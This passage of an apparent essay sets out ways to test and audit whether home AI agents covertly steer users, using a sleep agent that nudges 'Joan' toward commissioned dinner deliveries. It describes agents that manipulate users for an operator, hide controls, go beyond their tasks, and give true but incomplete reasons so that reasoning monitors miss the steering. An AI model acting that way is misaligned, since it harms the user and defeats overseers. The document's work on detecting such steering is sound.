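In the researchers' example, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. With a path-specific objective, the agent must calculate its score as if the person were still standing there, so it gains nothing by pushing them and takes the long path.

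The same calculation solves the problem with Joan's heating if we treat two facts as delicate: the temperature she finds comfortable and the effort it takes to override. The agent must then score 19 °C as if she still liked 21 °C and could still reach the control easily, whether it plans to hide the control or get her used to the cold. It counts 18 overrides at −1 point each and 3 points for saved energy, a total of −15. Setting the heating to 21 °C scores −1.8, so the agent chooses that.

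However, the objective only removes the agent's reason to cause a change. If the person falls into the river by accident, the agent still takes the short path, and Farquhar and colleagues consider this flexibility desirable in many cases. It looks less desirable in Joan's home if a faulty update hides the temperature control. If the agent starts from the app's current state, 19 °C again leads to only 1.8 overrides and scores +1.2, while 21 °C scores about −0.2. The agent would turn the heating down and have no reason to report the fault.

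Removing the incentive doesn't remove the influence either. The researchers tested their method on simulated users who became more interested in whatever they saw. Recommenders learned to predict clicks, and every ten steps the software replaced the worst of them with copies of the best, much as an operator might keep the most successful version of an agent. Making that selection path-specific slowed the drift in users' tastes with no meaningful loss of accuracy. But tastes still drifted, as they did even when recommendations were completely random. The method is safe only where unplanned side effects are unlikely to do harm, and the researchers know of no general way to prove that this condition holds.

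There are practical difficulties too, because the designer has to draw the arrows correctly and estimate what would have happened under the default. Experiments alone can't supply that estimate over more than one step, so the designer needs a simulation of the person or strong assumptions. The designer could instead keep using a saved model of the person's tastes, but Kasirzadeh and Evans object that people also change for their own reasons. If Joan has a baby and wants a warmer house, an agent that relies on last year's model of her will keep it too cold. The problem of separating changes the agent caused from those it didn't is still unsolved.

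The biggest weakness is that someone has to decide which influence to allow. In the recommender simulation, the researchers treated users' tastes as delicate but left the system free to build loyalty to the platform. That choice is reasonable, but it is a moral judgment that can't be derived from the mathematics. The choice is harder for Joan's sleep agent. She uses it to change her bedtime, so that can't be off limits. Her dinner should be, but a late meal might keep her awake, and then she might want help with that too.

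The person who decides what counts as delicate is also likely to work for the operator. A careful company could ask Joan what she wants and mark everything else as delicate, but one that earns a commission on her noodles has a financial reason not to mark dinner that way.

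## How to run a trial of an agent's influence

A trial could show whether Joan's sleep agent gets her to order more dinners than she otherwise would. There is no known published trial to copy, so a tester has to assemble the method from parts. Most are standard in medicine and psychology or come from tests of other agents. The rest are the author's own proposals, which nobody has tried.

| Step | Established practice | Proposed here |
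|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the behaviour the agent might steer | Choosing one main outcome and publishing the plan in advance | Working out the behaviour from what the operator earns money on |
| 2. Choose the comparison | Assigning treatments at random | Running the same agent with and without the undeclared aim |
| 3. Decide which levers to randomise | Varying several settings at once, or again each evening | Randomly withdrawing the agent's access to a lever |
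| 4. Record every action | Keeping a second log that the agent doesn't write | Logging the alternatives the agent passed over, and scoring propensity from them |
| 5. Measure behaviour | Comparing the groups, with a sample size calculated beforehand | Nothing new |
| 6. Tell participants and ask whether they endorse what happened | Explaining any concealment and letting people withdraw their data | Showing people their own log, and asking separately about the actions, the aim and the result |

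### Name the behaviour

The easiest way to guess an undeclared aim is to ask who pays the operator, and for what. Joan's operator earns a commission on delivered meals, so the behaviour to test is ordering an evening meal for delivery. The count should include orders from every delivery company, so that a switch from the pizzeria to the operator's partner isn't counted as an extra order.

A tester who doesn't know what the agent might be aiming for could measure 20 behaviours, such as spending, screen time and bedtime. At the usual 5% threshold, about one of the 20 will seem to change by chance. Testing many behaviours is a reasonable way to find one the agent may be influencing, but the tester then needs fresh data to confirm the effect.

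The tester should publish the main outcome, the number of evenings and the planned analysis before collecting any data. Researchers call this *preregistration*. Without it, an operator could measure 20 behaviours and report only the ones that stayed the same.

### Choose the comparison

An *arm* is a set of homes or evenings that get the same treatment. The most informative trial has three arms: a fixed schedule with no agent, the agent without the undeclared aim, and the agent with that aim.

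Comparing the two agents isolates the effect of the aim. They should have the same model, devices and instructions, apart from the line about meal deliveries. Comparing the honest agent with the fixed schedule shows how an agent without that aim affects people's dinners. An agent that dims the kitchen early only to help people sleep might also increase takeaway orders, and a trial without a fixed schedule would miss this.

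Each arm adds cost, so many testers will run only two. A company's own safety team can delete the line in the instructions that gives the agent its aim, so it should compare the agent with and without that line. A regulator or customer may not be able to see the instructions, and sometimes there is no line to delete because the agent learned from its reward to steer people. In those cases the tester has to compare the agent with a fixed schedule, and the result will mix the effect of the aim with the effect of having an agent at all.

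A badly chosen control can also hide an effect. In Google DeepMind's health studies, the control group read cards that looked like focus-group reviews. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that this format may have made the cards more appealing, and the model seem less effective by comparison. Similarly, if the control were a fixed schedule that dimmed the kitchen at six every evening, the dimming itself could influence residents and make a steering agent look harmless.

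A design that needs fewer homes gives the second agent the opposite aim, fewer deliveries. Suppose people normally order on 20% of evenings, and the two agents move this to 15% and 25%. By the calculation used later in this section, 18 homes would be enough to detect that gap, compared with 78 for a gap half the size. However, the tester can't tell how much each agent contributed.

### Decide which levers to randomise

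| What the tester randomises | What the trial shows | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The aim | The combined effect of everything the agent chooses to do | It doesn't show which lever mattered |
| Each setting, such as a bright or dim kitchen | How that setting affects people | The tester picks the settings, so the trial says little about the agent |
| The agent's access to each lever | How much influence the agent loses without it | The agent may get the same result with another lever |

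Someone deciding whether to approve an agent should randomise its aim first. If that trial shows that the agent has influence, a second trial can randomise its access to a lever, because an owner can withhold that access in practice.

A tester can study several levers at once by randomly deciding each evening, separately for the lights, the feed and the calendar, whether the agent may control them. The same evenings then provide evidence on all three. This *factorial* design works best when the effects add up. In Joan's case they probably don't, because a late meeting matters more when the fridge is empty. Detecting that two levers reinforce each other takes about four times as many evenings as detecting an effect of the same size from one lever.

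An agent's actions also differ in how long their effects last. A tester can randomise the kitchen lights every evening, as HeartSteps randomised walking suggestions at each decision point. But a grocery order affects several dinners, and an account that the agent adds to a feed stays there, so a tester has to randomise these actions by week or by home.

Before randomising the evenings, the tester must decide which ones count. Suppose the tester includes only evenings when Joan is home by seven. If the agent books a meeting that keeps her at work until eight, that evening is excluded, even though it is the kind the trial should capture.

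### Record every action

For each change, the log should record the time, the old and new settings, the request that the change served, and who altered the setting next. It should also include reminders that the agent postponed or cancelled.

The log also needs to include the options the agent rejected. An entry that reads "meeting booked, Wednesday 5:45" looks harmless unless the reader can see that Thursday at 11 was free. Few systems are likely to record these options, so the tester will probably have to save the calendar and the list of candidate posts when the agent makes each decision.

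The agent shouldn't be the only source of information about what it did. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) checked programming agents' actions using both a small program that intercepted their commands and each agent's own stream of events. In a home, the independent record could come from the lighting hub and the calendar service.

The same study shows that a test's instructions can easily change the behaviour it measures. When the instructions for a harmless task spelled out what Anthropic's Claude Code was allowed to touch, it never went beyond the task. When the researchers removed that statement and left everything else the same, it went beyond the task in 17.1% of cases. A tester who adds "change only what Joan's sleep requires" would therefore mostly learn whether the agent obeys that sentence. The trial should use the same instructions that customers' agents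 run on.

### Score the agent's propensity

In this trial, *propensity* is the share of the agent's choices of settings that favour the undeclared aim and are not needed for the user's request. Google DeepMind's version counts manipulative phrases instead.

*OverAct* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) provides a good precedent for judging what a request needs. It tested whether agents fetch more private data than a request requires, in areas that included smart homes and calendars. Two people independently listed the smallest set of tools that would satisfy each request, and their lists agreed closely (kappa was 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). A program then counted every extra tool that an agent used.

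An action was unnecessary if the agent had an alternative that would have served the request at least as well and favoured the aim less. This rule is better than counting tools, which isn't enough to detect influence. Joan's agent had to use the calendar tool to book her colleague's meeting, but it didn't have to choose 5:45.

Raters should see the request, the action and the alternatives, but not which arm the evening belonged to. One group judges whether the request needed the action, and another judges whether the action makes a delivery more likely. Keeping the groups apart stops a rater who has spotted the commercial benefit from judging the need more harshly. Applied to Joan's evening, the scoring might look like this:

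| Action | Needed for her request? | Favours delivery? | Why a rater might disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the grocery task to Thursday | No | Yes | She wants to sleep better, and an evening without screens might help |
| Book the meeting at 5:45 on Wednesday | No, Thursday at 11 was free | Yes | The colleague may have wanted the earliest time |
| Dim the kitchen to 30% before seven | No, she goes to bed at about eleven | Yes | Some people want low light all evening |
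| Move the noodle photograph up eleven places | No | Yes | It is a calm post from a friend, as she asked |
| Dim the bedroom at 10:15 | Yes | No | There is little to dispute |

On this scoring, the agent's propensity is 80% (four out of five). A rater who accepts the sleep-related reasons for moving the groceries and dimming the kitchen would put it at 40%. The same raters should therefore score the honest agent too. A strict rater will be strict with both, so the gap between the two agents' scores is more trustworthy than either score alone.

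Disagreement is likely to be greatest when the request is vague. People who judged 340 of the extra tool calls in Zhang and colleagues' test found 71% unwanted, 17% neutral and 12% wanted. The unwanted share was 93% after precise requests and 64% after vague ones. "Help me sleep better" is very vague, so raters will mark some actions as unneeded that Joan would have welcomed.

Automated raters don't remove the problem. The AI model that Akbulut and colleagues used to spot manipulative phrases matched expert labels 95% of the time on clear examples, but matched human labels only 57% of the time on a set of harder cases. When experts reviewed a few of those harder cases, their agreement was 0.15 with the model and slightly below zero with ordinary raters, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. An operator could probably find some group of raters who would judge its agent not manipulative.

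In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026), automated judges score how far a programming agent went beyond its instructions separately from how serious the consequences were. A judge can also mark a verdict as a "tough call". A tester of home agents could use a similar mark to publish two propensity figures, one that includes borderline actions and one that leaves them out.

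A percentage alone is easy to manipulate. If Joan's agent also made 15 pointless adjustments to the bedroom thermostat, its propensity would fall from 80% to 20% without changing its effect on her dinner. The tester should also report how many steering actions the agent took per evening.

### Measure what people do

*Efficacy* is the difference in behaviour between arms. If people order dinner on 25% of evenings when the agent has the aim and on 20% when it doesn't, the agent's efficacy is five percentage points.

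Some studies count how often people do what the AI system favours, which doesn't measure how much the system influenced them. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a trial of warnings about manipulative chat and defines compliance as the share of steered decisions in which the person picked the favoured option. A compliance rate of 25% for Joan would overstate the agent's influence, because on most of the evenings she complied, she would have ordered anyway. Measuring what the agent added requires a comparison with another arm.

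Each way of counting dinners has a weakness. Delivery receipts are accurate but miss phone orders. Bank records cover more orders but reveal much else about a person. A nightly message asking what people ate covers every dinner, but it also makes them think about dinner every night. The agent's own log is free, but it comes from the system being tested. Receipts, plus a question on a few randomly chosen evenings, would be a sensible compromise.

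### Why ratings of the agent are not enough

Asking people whether they trust the agent and think it serves them well can fail, though it would be much cheaper. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) reports an experiment that shows why. The researchers asked 240 Americans with stock-market experience to rank three drug companies as investments, discuss them with an AI model and then rank them again. The model argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance and presented that ranking as its own judgement.

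For half the participants, the model tied its arguments to facts about their lives, such as their job, income and household. The recommendation and the evidence about the companies stayed the same. The participants who received these personalised arguments changed their ranking more often than the others (59.2% compared with 35.0%) and moved further towards the model's ranking. But their ratings of the model showed no detectable change on any of seven measures: the quality of its answers, whether it was right, its intelligence, its likeability, two kinds of trust, and whether they would use it again.

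A company that monitored only those seven ratings would have concluded that personalisation made no difference. The people who disagreed most with the model at the start moved furthest towards it, although they were less likely to think it was right.

One self-report question did detect the change. When asked how much the AI had influenced them, people given personalised arguments averaged 5.20 out of 7, compared with 4.46 for the others. Any trial should include that question, but it may work less well in a home. Participants in this study could easily tell that the model was talking about their lives, whereas most people in the feed experiment by Piccardi and colleagues didn't notice that software had reordered the posts they saw.

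The study is limited as evidence about home agents because it tested influence through words, on a hypothetical choice that people made minutes after the chat. Personalisation affected that choice but had no detectable effect on how likely people said they were to invest in each company. The experiment is good evidence that ratings of an AI system can stay the same while some decisions change, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

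### How many evenings the trial needs

Suppose people order dinner on 20% of evenings, and the tester wants to detect a rise to 25%. The usual standard is 80% power at the 5% level. This means that the trial would detect a real rise of that size four times out of five, and would report a difference only one time in 20 if none existed. The standard formula gives:

evenings per arm = 7.85 × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.75) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,091

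The 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level. The brackets contain the variance of a yes-or-no outcome in each arm. The last term is the difference squared, so halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of evenings needed.

A trial with two arms needs 2,182 evenings in total, or 78 homes for 28 evenings each if every home spends about half its evenings in each arm. A rise of five points corresponds to a d of about 0.12. This effect size is a sensible target because it matches Maier and colleagues' corrected estimate for structural nudges.

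Real homes are less tidy than the formula assumes. The figures below are the author's own calculations, and each changes one thing about the basic plan:

| Situation | Homes needed for 28 evenings |
|---|---|
| Basic plan, with each evening randomised separately | 78 |
| A fifth of the evenings go missing | 98 |
| Half the effect carries over to the next evening | 142 |
| Same carry-over, but the tester randomises by week and drops the first evening of each week | 114 |
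| The tester randomises whole homes | 290 |
| Someone the agent can't influence decides dinner half the time | 300 |
| The real rise is two points | 465 |

#### Carry-over

If the agent delays the groceries on Tuesday, the fridge is still empty on Wednesday, even if the home is in the honest arm that day. Suppose half the effect lasts one more evening and half of the honest evenings follow a steered one. The average order rate in the honest arm then rises from 20% to 21.25%. The measured difference shrinks from 5 points to 3.75, and the trial needs almost twice as many homes.

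Randomising by week solves most of this, because the tester can discard the first evening after each possible switch. It makes the estimate somewhat less precise, since evenings in the same week resemble each other. For example, a family with visitors may cook all week. The figure of 114 assumes a correlation of 0.05 between evenings in the same week, beyond what the home's usual habits explain.

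Some effects last longer than any gap between weeks. Joan may develop a taste for noodles, or the agent may learn on steered evenings what works and remember it. The tester then has to assign each home to one arm for the whole trial. Homes differ a lot in how often they order, and they no longer serve as their own comparison. The standard correction multiplies the sample by:

1 + (evenings per home − 1) × correlation between evenings in the same home

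With 28 evenings and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 3.7. That correlation means that homes' usual ordering rates have a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points. If each home's habits stayed stable, recording everyone's dinners for 28 evenings before the trial and adjusting for those habits would reduce the number of homes needed from 290 to about 124.

#### Shared households

People who live together usually eat together, so two partners provide less than twice as much evidence as one person. If partners' dinners have a correlation of 0.8, then 78 people in 39 couples provide about as much evidence as 43 people who live apart. The simplest solution is to count each home once per evening.

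Other residents can also dilute the effect. If Joan's partner ignores the agent and chooses their dinner every other night, a five-point effect on Joan's choices becomes 2.5 points for the household. Recruiting only people who live alone would be cheaper, but the results might not apply to families.

#### Dropout

Recruiting more homes makes up for lost evenings but doesn't fix the bias that arises when people who leave differ from those who stay. Suppose half the homes in the steered arm are susceptible and order on 30% of evenings, while the rest stay at the baseline of 20%. If 40% of the susceptible homes notice their spending and quit, the arm's average falls from 25% to 23.75%, and the effect looks a quarter smaller than it is.

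The standard remedy is to count everyone in the arm they were randomly assigned to, and to keep collecting their outcomes after they stop using the agent. Here, the tester would need to ask at the start for permission to count delivery receipts until the trial ends. The tester should also report how many homes left each arm, because a higher number in the steered arm would itself be a warning.

### Simulated users, laboratory flats and real homes

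| | Simulated users | A laboratory flat | Real homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Low, with thousands of evenings in a day | High per evening, since one flat hosts one household at a time | High overall, with equipment, recruitment and months of support |
| Realism | Good for what the agent does, poor for how people respond | Real light, hunger and tiredness, but somebody else's kitchen | The person's own food, money, colleagues and habits |
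| Ethics | Nobody to harm | Informed adults, short stays and staff nearby | Lasting habits, real spending, and relatives and guests who never signed up |
| Best use | Measuring propensity | Testing one strong lever | Measuring efficacy |

Simulated users are language models that play the part of a person. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, compared them with people in an earlier experiment who chose whether to rely on an AI system's answer or look it up. The best simulation in the main comparison was off by an average of 22.5 percentage points on how often people relied on the AI. It was off by 8.3 points on how reliance differed between subjects, such as law and mathematics, while assuming no difference would have been off by only 4.6.

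They used fairly small open models, but a better model may not solve the problem. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulators do the same customer-service tasks with the same agent, and found that more capable models were not reliably more lifelike. Most of the general-purpose simulators were too cooperative. They volunteered information and complained less when things went wrong, and the agent succeeded with them up to 78% of the time, compared with 64% for people. Simulated residents might therefore tolerate a dim kitchen that real ones would brighten.

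In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to nine points depending on which model simulated the user. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

*Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025), however, cites research in which language models predicted the results of economic field experiments, though with blind spots around gender, ethnicity and social norms. Hardly any data exist on how one tired person reacts to a dark kitchen, so that is harder to predict than the result of a kind of experiment that has already been published.

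Simulation is more useful for measuring propensity, because the agent makes real choices even in a simulated household. But it can still mislead, as Akbulut and colleagues found when their model used manipulative phrases more often with simulated people than with real ones. A sensible order is to run thousands of simulated evenings to see which levers the agent uses, and then test those levers on people. Zhou and colleagues similarly recommend broad simulation followed by a smaller human check that includes both easy and hard cases.

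A laboratory flat is a furnished home full of sensors where volunteers stay for a few days. It suits questions about the effect of a single change, such as whether dim light discourages cooking. One flat would need six years to supply the 2,182 evenings in the basic plan. But if a dark kitchen raised the share of evenings with a takeaway order from 20% to 40%, 158 evenings, or about five months, would be enough. People behave differently when they know researchers are watching, and a visitor with no food of their own might order in whatever the lighting.

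### Consent to a test of covert influence

Participants can't give fully informed consent unless the tester tells them that the agent is meant to get them to order more dinners, but once they know this, the aim is no longer undeclared. Testers can handle this problem in three ways.

*Full disclosure* respects people most. It may also affect the result less than one would expect, since in the research on ordinary nudges described earlier, telling people about a nudge didn't change how well it worked. But those nudges mostly served aims that people could accept. People who know that the agent earns a commission on the dinners they order may cook instead because they resent it, and that would change the result.

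*A cover story with an explanation afterwards* keeps behaviour most natural. Akbulut and colleagues told participants that they were trying out an investment or health platform, or that the study had partners among local civic groups. At the end, participants watched a video, read an explanation and had to pass a quiz on it. An internal ethics board chaired by independent academics supervised the work. Rahman and colleagues also hid that they had assigned the model's ranking, then disclosed this and let people withdraw their data. Hiding an agent's influence in somebody's home for a month would be a much larger deception than either experiment, each of which took place in a single online session with little or no money at stake.

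*Agreed concealment* lies between the two, and is the best choice for most home trials. The tester tells people that on some evenings the agent will try to change one everyday habit, and that they will learn which one at the end. Before the trial, each person sees a list of ten possible habits and crosses out any they don't want the agent to try to change. For example, someone who has had an eating disorder could cross out meals. The tester then enrols only people who left the real target on the list. Participants may be more alert than ordinary customers, so the trial could underestimate the agent's influence.

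Whichever option the tester picks, every adult in the home should consent, and an independent person should be able to stop the trial. The tester should cap extra spending beforehand and refund it afterwards, but not announce the refund in advance, because knowing about it might encourage people to order. An ethics committee would have to approve this further concealment.

Akbulut and colleagues argue that researchers can't justify causing real harm in an experiment, so they measure small, harmless changes as an indicator of more serious ones. Trials in homes have the same limit. Researchers can test whether an agent gets people to buy more noodles, but not whether it can draw a gambler back to betting, and the noodle result is weak evidence about the gambler.

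### Tell participants and ask what they endorse

At the end, the tester tells each household what the aim was and shows them the log of their own evenings. A single evening is rarely enough to show that the agent influenced a household, so the tester should say that the agent was trying to increase orders, not that it caused any particular order.

The tester then asks three separate questions. Does the person accept the individual changes, such as the dimmer kitchen? Do they accept that the agent had this aim without telling them? Are they content with what they ended up doing? A single question about satisfaction would not separate these reactions. Joan might like the lighting and enjoy the noodles, yet be furious about the commission.

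The answers need a baseline, because an agent that has changed what people like may also have changed what they approve of. Before the trial, the tester should ask people how often they want to cook, perhaps among questions about other habits to avoid revealing the target. If Joan said in March that she wanted to cook four nights a week, but in April she cooks two and says she is happy with that, the tester should report both answers.

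People may withdraw their data once they know the truth. Those who feel most used are probably the most likely to do so, which would make the agent look more acceptable than it was. The tester must respect their choice, but can still publish how many people withdrew from each arm.

Finally, the tester has to undo what the agent did. Otherwise, Joan's lighting schedule, standing automations and added food accounts could stay in place after the trial, as the last default did in most of the Delaware rooms.

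## How to check an agent already in use

Once an agent is running someone's home, there is no identical home without the agent to compare it with. Suppose Joan ordered dinner on six evenings in September and on nine in October, after she connected her sleep agent. The rise could have come from the agent, darker evenings, a deadline at work, or chance. If Joan's habits hadn't changed and she ordered on a fifth of evenings on average, her total would still rise by three or more from one month to the next about one time in five.

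Inspecting the agent's actions one at a time doesn't help much either, because a meeting at 5:45 and a kitchen light at 30% are both ordinary. The influence would show up as a pattern, such as a kitchen that is dim on evenings when Joan would probably cook and bright when she has already ordered dinner. Seeing that pattern takes a record of many evenings and something to compare them with.

### What permission rules cover

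Permissions are the easiest to inspect, because the owner can read them before the agent does anything. Google's rules focus on actions that could do serious harm the first time they happen. Home MCP doesn't allow an agent to unlock a door, Constantin reports. According to 9to5Google, Google's 2021 rules for apps required a second check from the user before an app unlocked a door or left a device "in an unprotected state", though developers could let users turn that check off.

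Google's *Data security and privacy on linked third-party app* describes the same approach. Apps need special certification before they can ask for access to sensitive devices such as locks. For other devices, an app can request access to any type Google has approved it for, and a manager of the home can grant or revoke access by type.

Under rules like these, dimming a kitchen light 200 times counts as 200 permitted actions. Neither Google's page on linked apps nor Constantin's account of the Home MCP documentation mentions a limit on repeated harmless-looking actions. Google may still have one, so anyone approving an agent for many homes should ask Google.

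Google's policies for Google Home developers come closer. They allow Google to act against a developer over "a pattern of harmful behavior", and list user feedback among the signs of abuse it looks for. But a customer who is sleeping better has no reason to complain, so feedback probably wouldn't expose Joan's agent.

Home Assistant gives owners finer control. Its main connection has a read-only option that prevents an agent from changing anything, but it is off by default. Home Assistant also offers a separate web address for each set of tools, and the read-only option doesn't apply to these addresses. An owner could therefore turn on read-only for the main connection, paste one of the other addresses into Claude, and unknowingly give it control.

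The default setting also gives the agent access to any tools that later add-ons include, so its permissions can grow without a new decision by the owner. Claude asks before it uses a tool, but an owner who has already approved many lighting changes can choose "always allow", and Claude will then make all later ones without asking.

The most useful precaution is to withhold controls that the agent doesn't need. In Home Assistant, the owner can limit an agent to the device-control tools and choose which devices those tools can reach. Joan's agent needs the bedroom lights, but taking away the kitchen lights would remove one of its four means of influence with almost no harm to her sleep. Permissions can't help with controls that the agent needs, though. A scheduling agent, for example, has to be able to schedule meetings, including late ones.

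### What the logs record

The Google Home app lists recent activity. According to Google's help page, the list shows activity from compatible devices made by other companies, including lights and appliances, only with a paid subscription. In an information sheet for that subscription, Google (2026) advertises a history covering all the home's devices and 30 or 60 days of recordings triggered by events.

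The Home History stored in a person's Google account lasts longer. Google's *Manage & delete your Gemini for Home activity* gives the default as 18 months, which the user can change to 3 or 36 months or to no automatic deletion. Heating, lighting and appetite change with the seasons, so Joan could use 18 months of history to compare this November with last November, whereas three months would reach back only to late summer. The user can also delete single entries, so a gap in the history doesn't necessarily mean that nothing happened.

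Customers may find it hard to see the data a company stores about them. Nest, Google's brand of thermostats and cameras, keeps some data until the user removes it or deletes the account, according to its retention statement. Yet in the forum thread *How can I download the history of my Nest thermostat*, a user called Royalboater wanted months or years of records and could find only about seven days. A reply said the forum's staff couldn't help users retrieve their data and sent them to another forum.

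Logs can also miss overrides, which are often the most useful entries. In *Activity Log not reflecting temp changes*, SLA252 describes a landlord's thermostat in a rented flat. The tenant came home at about two in the morning and turned it up from 68 to 70°F (20 to 21°C). The app showed the new temperature, but the activity log didn't record the change. This is a single complaint, and the cause may have been a temporary fault. An auditor can test for the problem in a minute by turning the dial and checking the log.

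In the same complaint, the landlord could tell when the tenant came home. A log that would help a resident check an agent would also help a landlord, partner or operator watch the resident. Before keeping a longer log, a household should agree who can open it.

In Home Assistant, the owner keeps the records on their own computer and can decide how long to store them. But an agent with full administrator access may be able to alter or delete the records that people would use to check it. Copying the records weekly to a place the agent can't reach would solve this with little effort. The owner could also create a separate account for the agent, which should make its changes easier to tell from the family's.

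Calendars are harder to audit. They show a meeting's current time, but usually not its previous time or which other times were free. An employer's administrators may have a log of changes to work calendars, but someone with a personal calendar would probably have to save a copy every day. Some companies also have legal duties to keep logs, which the next section covers.

Even a complete device log would not show why the agent did something. It might show that the kitchen lights went to 30% at 6:40, but not whether the agent dimmed them to help the person sleep, to make the room more comfortable or to sell them noodles. The closest record of the reason is usually in the agent's conversation history. The operator may have a fuller version of that history than the customer can see, one that includes the agent's standing instructions.

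### What monitors would miss

A company can have a second AI model watch the agent. TechBriefly's *Google uses Gemini critic model to monitor Chrome agents* (2025) describes such a setup for agents in the Chrome browser. One model checks the web addresses the agent tries to visit. Chrome also asks the user before the agent buys something, sends a message or opens a sensitive site such as a bank's.

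This works well for harm that is visible in a single step, such as a visit to a fraudulent shop, but Joan's agent never takes a step like that. If the software had asked her to confirm the 5:45 meeting, she would have said yes.

A monitor that checks only the agent's messages would see "Evening lighting on" and flag nothing. Many models also write out some reasoning before they act, and a monitor that checks this reasoning would catch an agent that writes "a late meeting will make her order in". However, an agent can instead write a true but incomplete reason, such as that 5:45 is the first time that suits both people.

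An agent can sometimes steer a person without planning to, so its reasoning may show no sign of it. An agent that learned from rewards to hide the temperature control may have no written thought about hiding it. The same can happen when an operator keeps whichever instructions earn the most. If a seller has steered the agent, for example with a preselected box, the agent may sincerely describe its purchase as a convenient choice.

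A monitor would have a better chance if the company gave it six months of the agent's actions and the options the agent rejected, and asked it to compare evenings. It would then look for patterns in behaviour, as a human auditor would, and those patterns could have the same innocent explanations. Joan, for instance, cooks mostly on weeknights, when she also most needs to sleep, so even an honest agent might dim the house more on those evenings.

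### An audit based on each user's choices

An auditor can look for signs of steering in the person's behaviour instead of inspecting the agent. George, Iyer and colleagues propose a way to do this in *Attractor Inversion*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML. In their study, an adversarial program controlled people's rewards in two tasks like those Dezfouli and colleagues had used. One task was to choose between two options, and the other was to respond to one signal but not another.

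The method starts with a very small neural network that predicts a person's next choice from their earlier choices and rewards. To choose its size, the researchers split the data in 25 ways, fitting networks on one part and testing them on the rest. A network with four internal units performed best every time. With so few units, researchers can plot how the network's prediction changes after each event, which is hard with a large network.

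The prediction takes the form of a *logit*, written L, which is another way to express a probability:

probability of choosing an option = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−L)

A logit of zero means a 50% chance, and higher values mean a stronger preference. If a person keeps choosing the same option and never gets a reward, their preference shifts by less each time until it settles at a value called a *fixed point*. If nearby preferences move towards that value, it is also called an *attractor*.

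A simplified rule, invented here, shows the idea. Suppose each unrewarded choice closes 30% of the gap between the current preference and the resting point:

new L = old L + 0.3 × (resting point − old L)

If a person's preference for an option starts at zero and has a resting point of −0.24, it moves to −0.07, −0.12 and then −0.16. If the resting point is +1.11, it moves to 0.33, 0.57 and then 0.73, so the preference grows even though the option has stopped bringing rewards.

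George and colleagues report those two resting points for the choice task, without and with the adversary. If positive values mean a preference for the side the adversary favoured, the chance of choosing that side without any reward settled at about 44% without the adversary and 75% with it. To check whether the shift could be luck, they repeatedly shuffled the data between the two conditions. Fewer than one in a thousand shuffles produced a shift that large.

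In the second task, the resting point for the signal to hold back moved from −2.81 to +1.32. The resting point for the signal to respond split into several unstable ones, so a small disturbance would push the preference away from any of them. George and colleagues conclude that the adversary changes the whole pattern in which people's preferences settle, rather than manipulating them one choice at a time.

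At least the first result could have a less dramatic explanation. The adversary in Dezfouli and colleagues' experiment gave fewer rewards on its target side once a person had settled there, so people would often choose the target, get nothing and choose it again. A network fitted to those choices could show a higher resting point even if people were learning as they always had. The audit could still work, because the shift would be a sign of steering under either explanation, but the claim about what happens to people's decision-making would be weaker.

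A resting point is where a preference would end up if the same event kept happening. A large shift in it also needn't mean a large change in behaviour, because the event may be rare. In a similar task, Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary controlled the order of the signals, but the signal to hold back was rare, and people made only about two extra mistakes in 350 trials.

#### Predicting who is susceptible

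George and colleagues also report that a person's resting point beforehand predicts how susceptible they are. The correlation was −0.60, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none, so the resting point accounted for 36% of the variation in susceptibility between people. The people who resisted the adversary, coincidentally also 36%, had been almost indifferent between the options at the start.

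The slope was −0.86 logits per logit. These units suggest that susceptibility means the size of the shift. If so, people whose resting point started one logit lower shifted 0.86 logits more. They would then all have ended up in nearly the same place, and those who started furthest from it would have shifted more because they had further to go.

Measurement error can also create this kind of relationship. If someone's first measurement is too low by chance, the next will probably be higher, and the difference will look like a response to steering. Two unrelated measurements with equal spread would give a slope of −1 and a correlation of −0.71, not far from the reported figures. An auditor should therefore see the prediction tested on new people before labelling any customer as vulnerable. A dishonest operator could also use the label to identify the customers most worth steering.

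#### Using the audit at home

The proposed audit has three steps:

1. Fit a small network to a log of each user's choices and rewards.
2. Calculate the user's resting point for one option when it brings no reward.
3. Flag the user if that point drifts outside the range found in people whom nobody is steering.

Each step is harder in a home. Joan has dozens of options for dinner, compared with two in the laboratory task, and there is no clear reward to log because nobody has recorded whether she enjoyed her omelette. Her dinners would also supply data far more slowly. Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing attractor geometry in human decision making via low-dimensional RNNs*, point out that earlier work with networks of this kind mostly used simple tasks, such as choosing between two options.

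Joan's agent also influences her differently from the adversary, which decided when to give rewards. Her agent makes cooking harder, so her orders might double while her preference for noodles stayed the same. The audit would then find nothing. The method should suit games and feeds better, because people make hundreds of quick choices there and the software controls the rewards, such as points or likes.

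The third step needs data from similar people without a steering agent, and their range has to include ordinary changes in taste. In an invented example, 100 of 10,000 households have a steering agent, and the auditor sets the threshold so that 5% of unsteered households fall outside the range. The audit flags 80 of the 100 steered households and 495 of the other 9,900, so 86% of its flags are false. Any audit for something rare has this problem. A flag would be a reason to look more closely at a household's agent, but it wouldn't prove that the agent is steering.

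### Four checks to run during use

The following checks are the author's own proposals, and no one has published tests of how well they work on home agents. A household could run any of them, though a company with many customers would learn more from the first.

| Check | Cost | What it catches | How it fails | Likely false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random periods on a fixed schedule | Some less comfortable evenings | A change in behaviour, whichever lever caused it | One home supplies too few evenings | Chance, especially with repeated testing |
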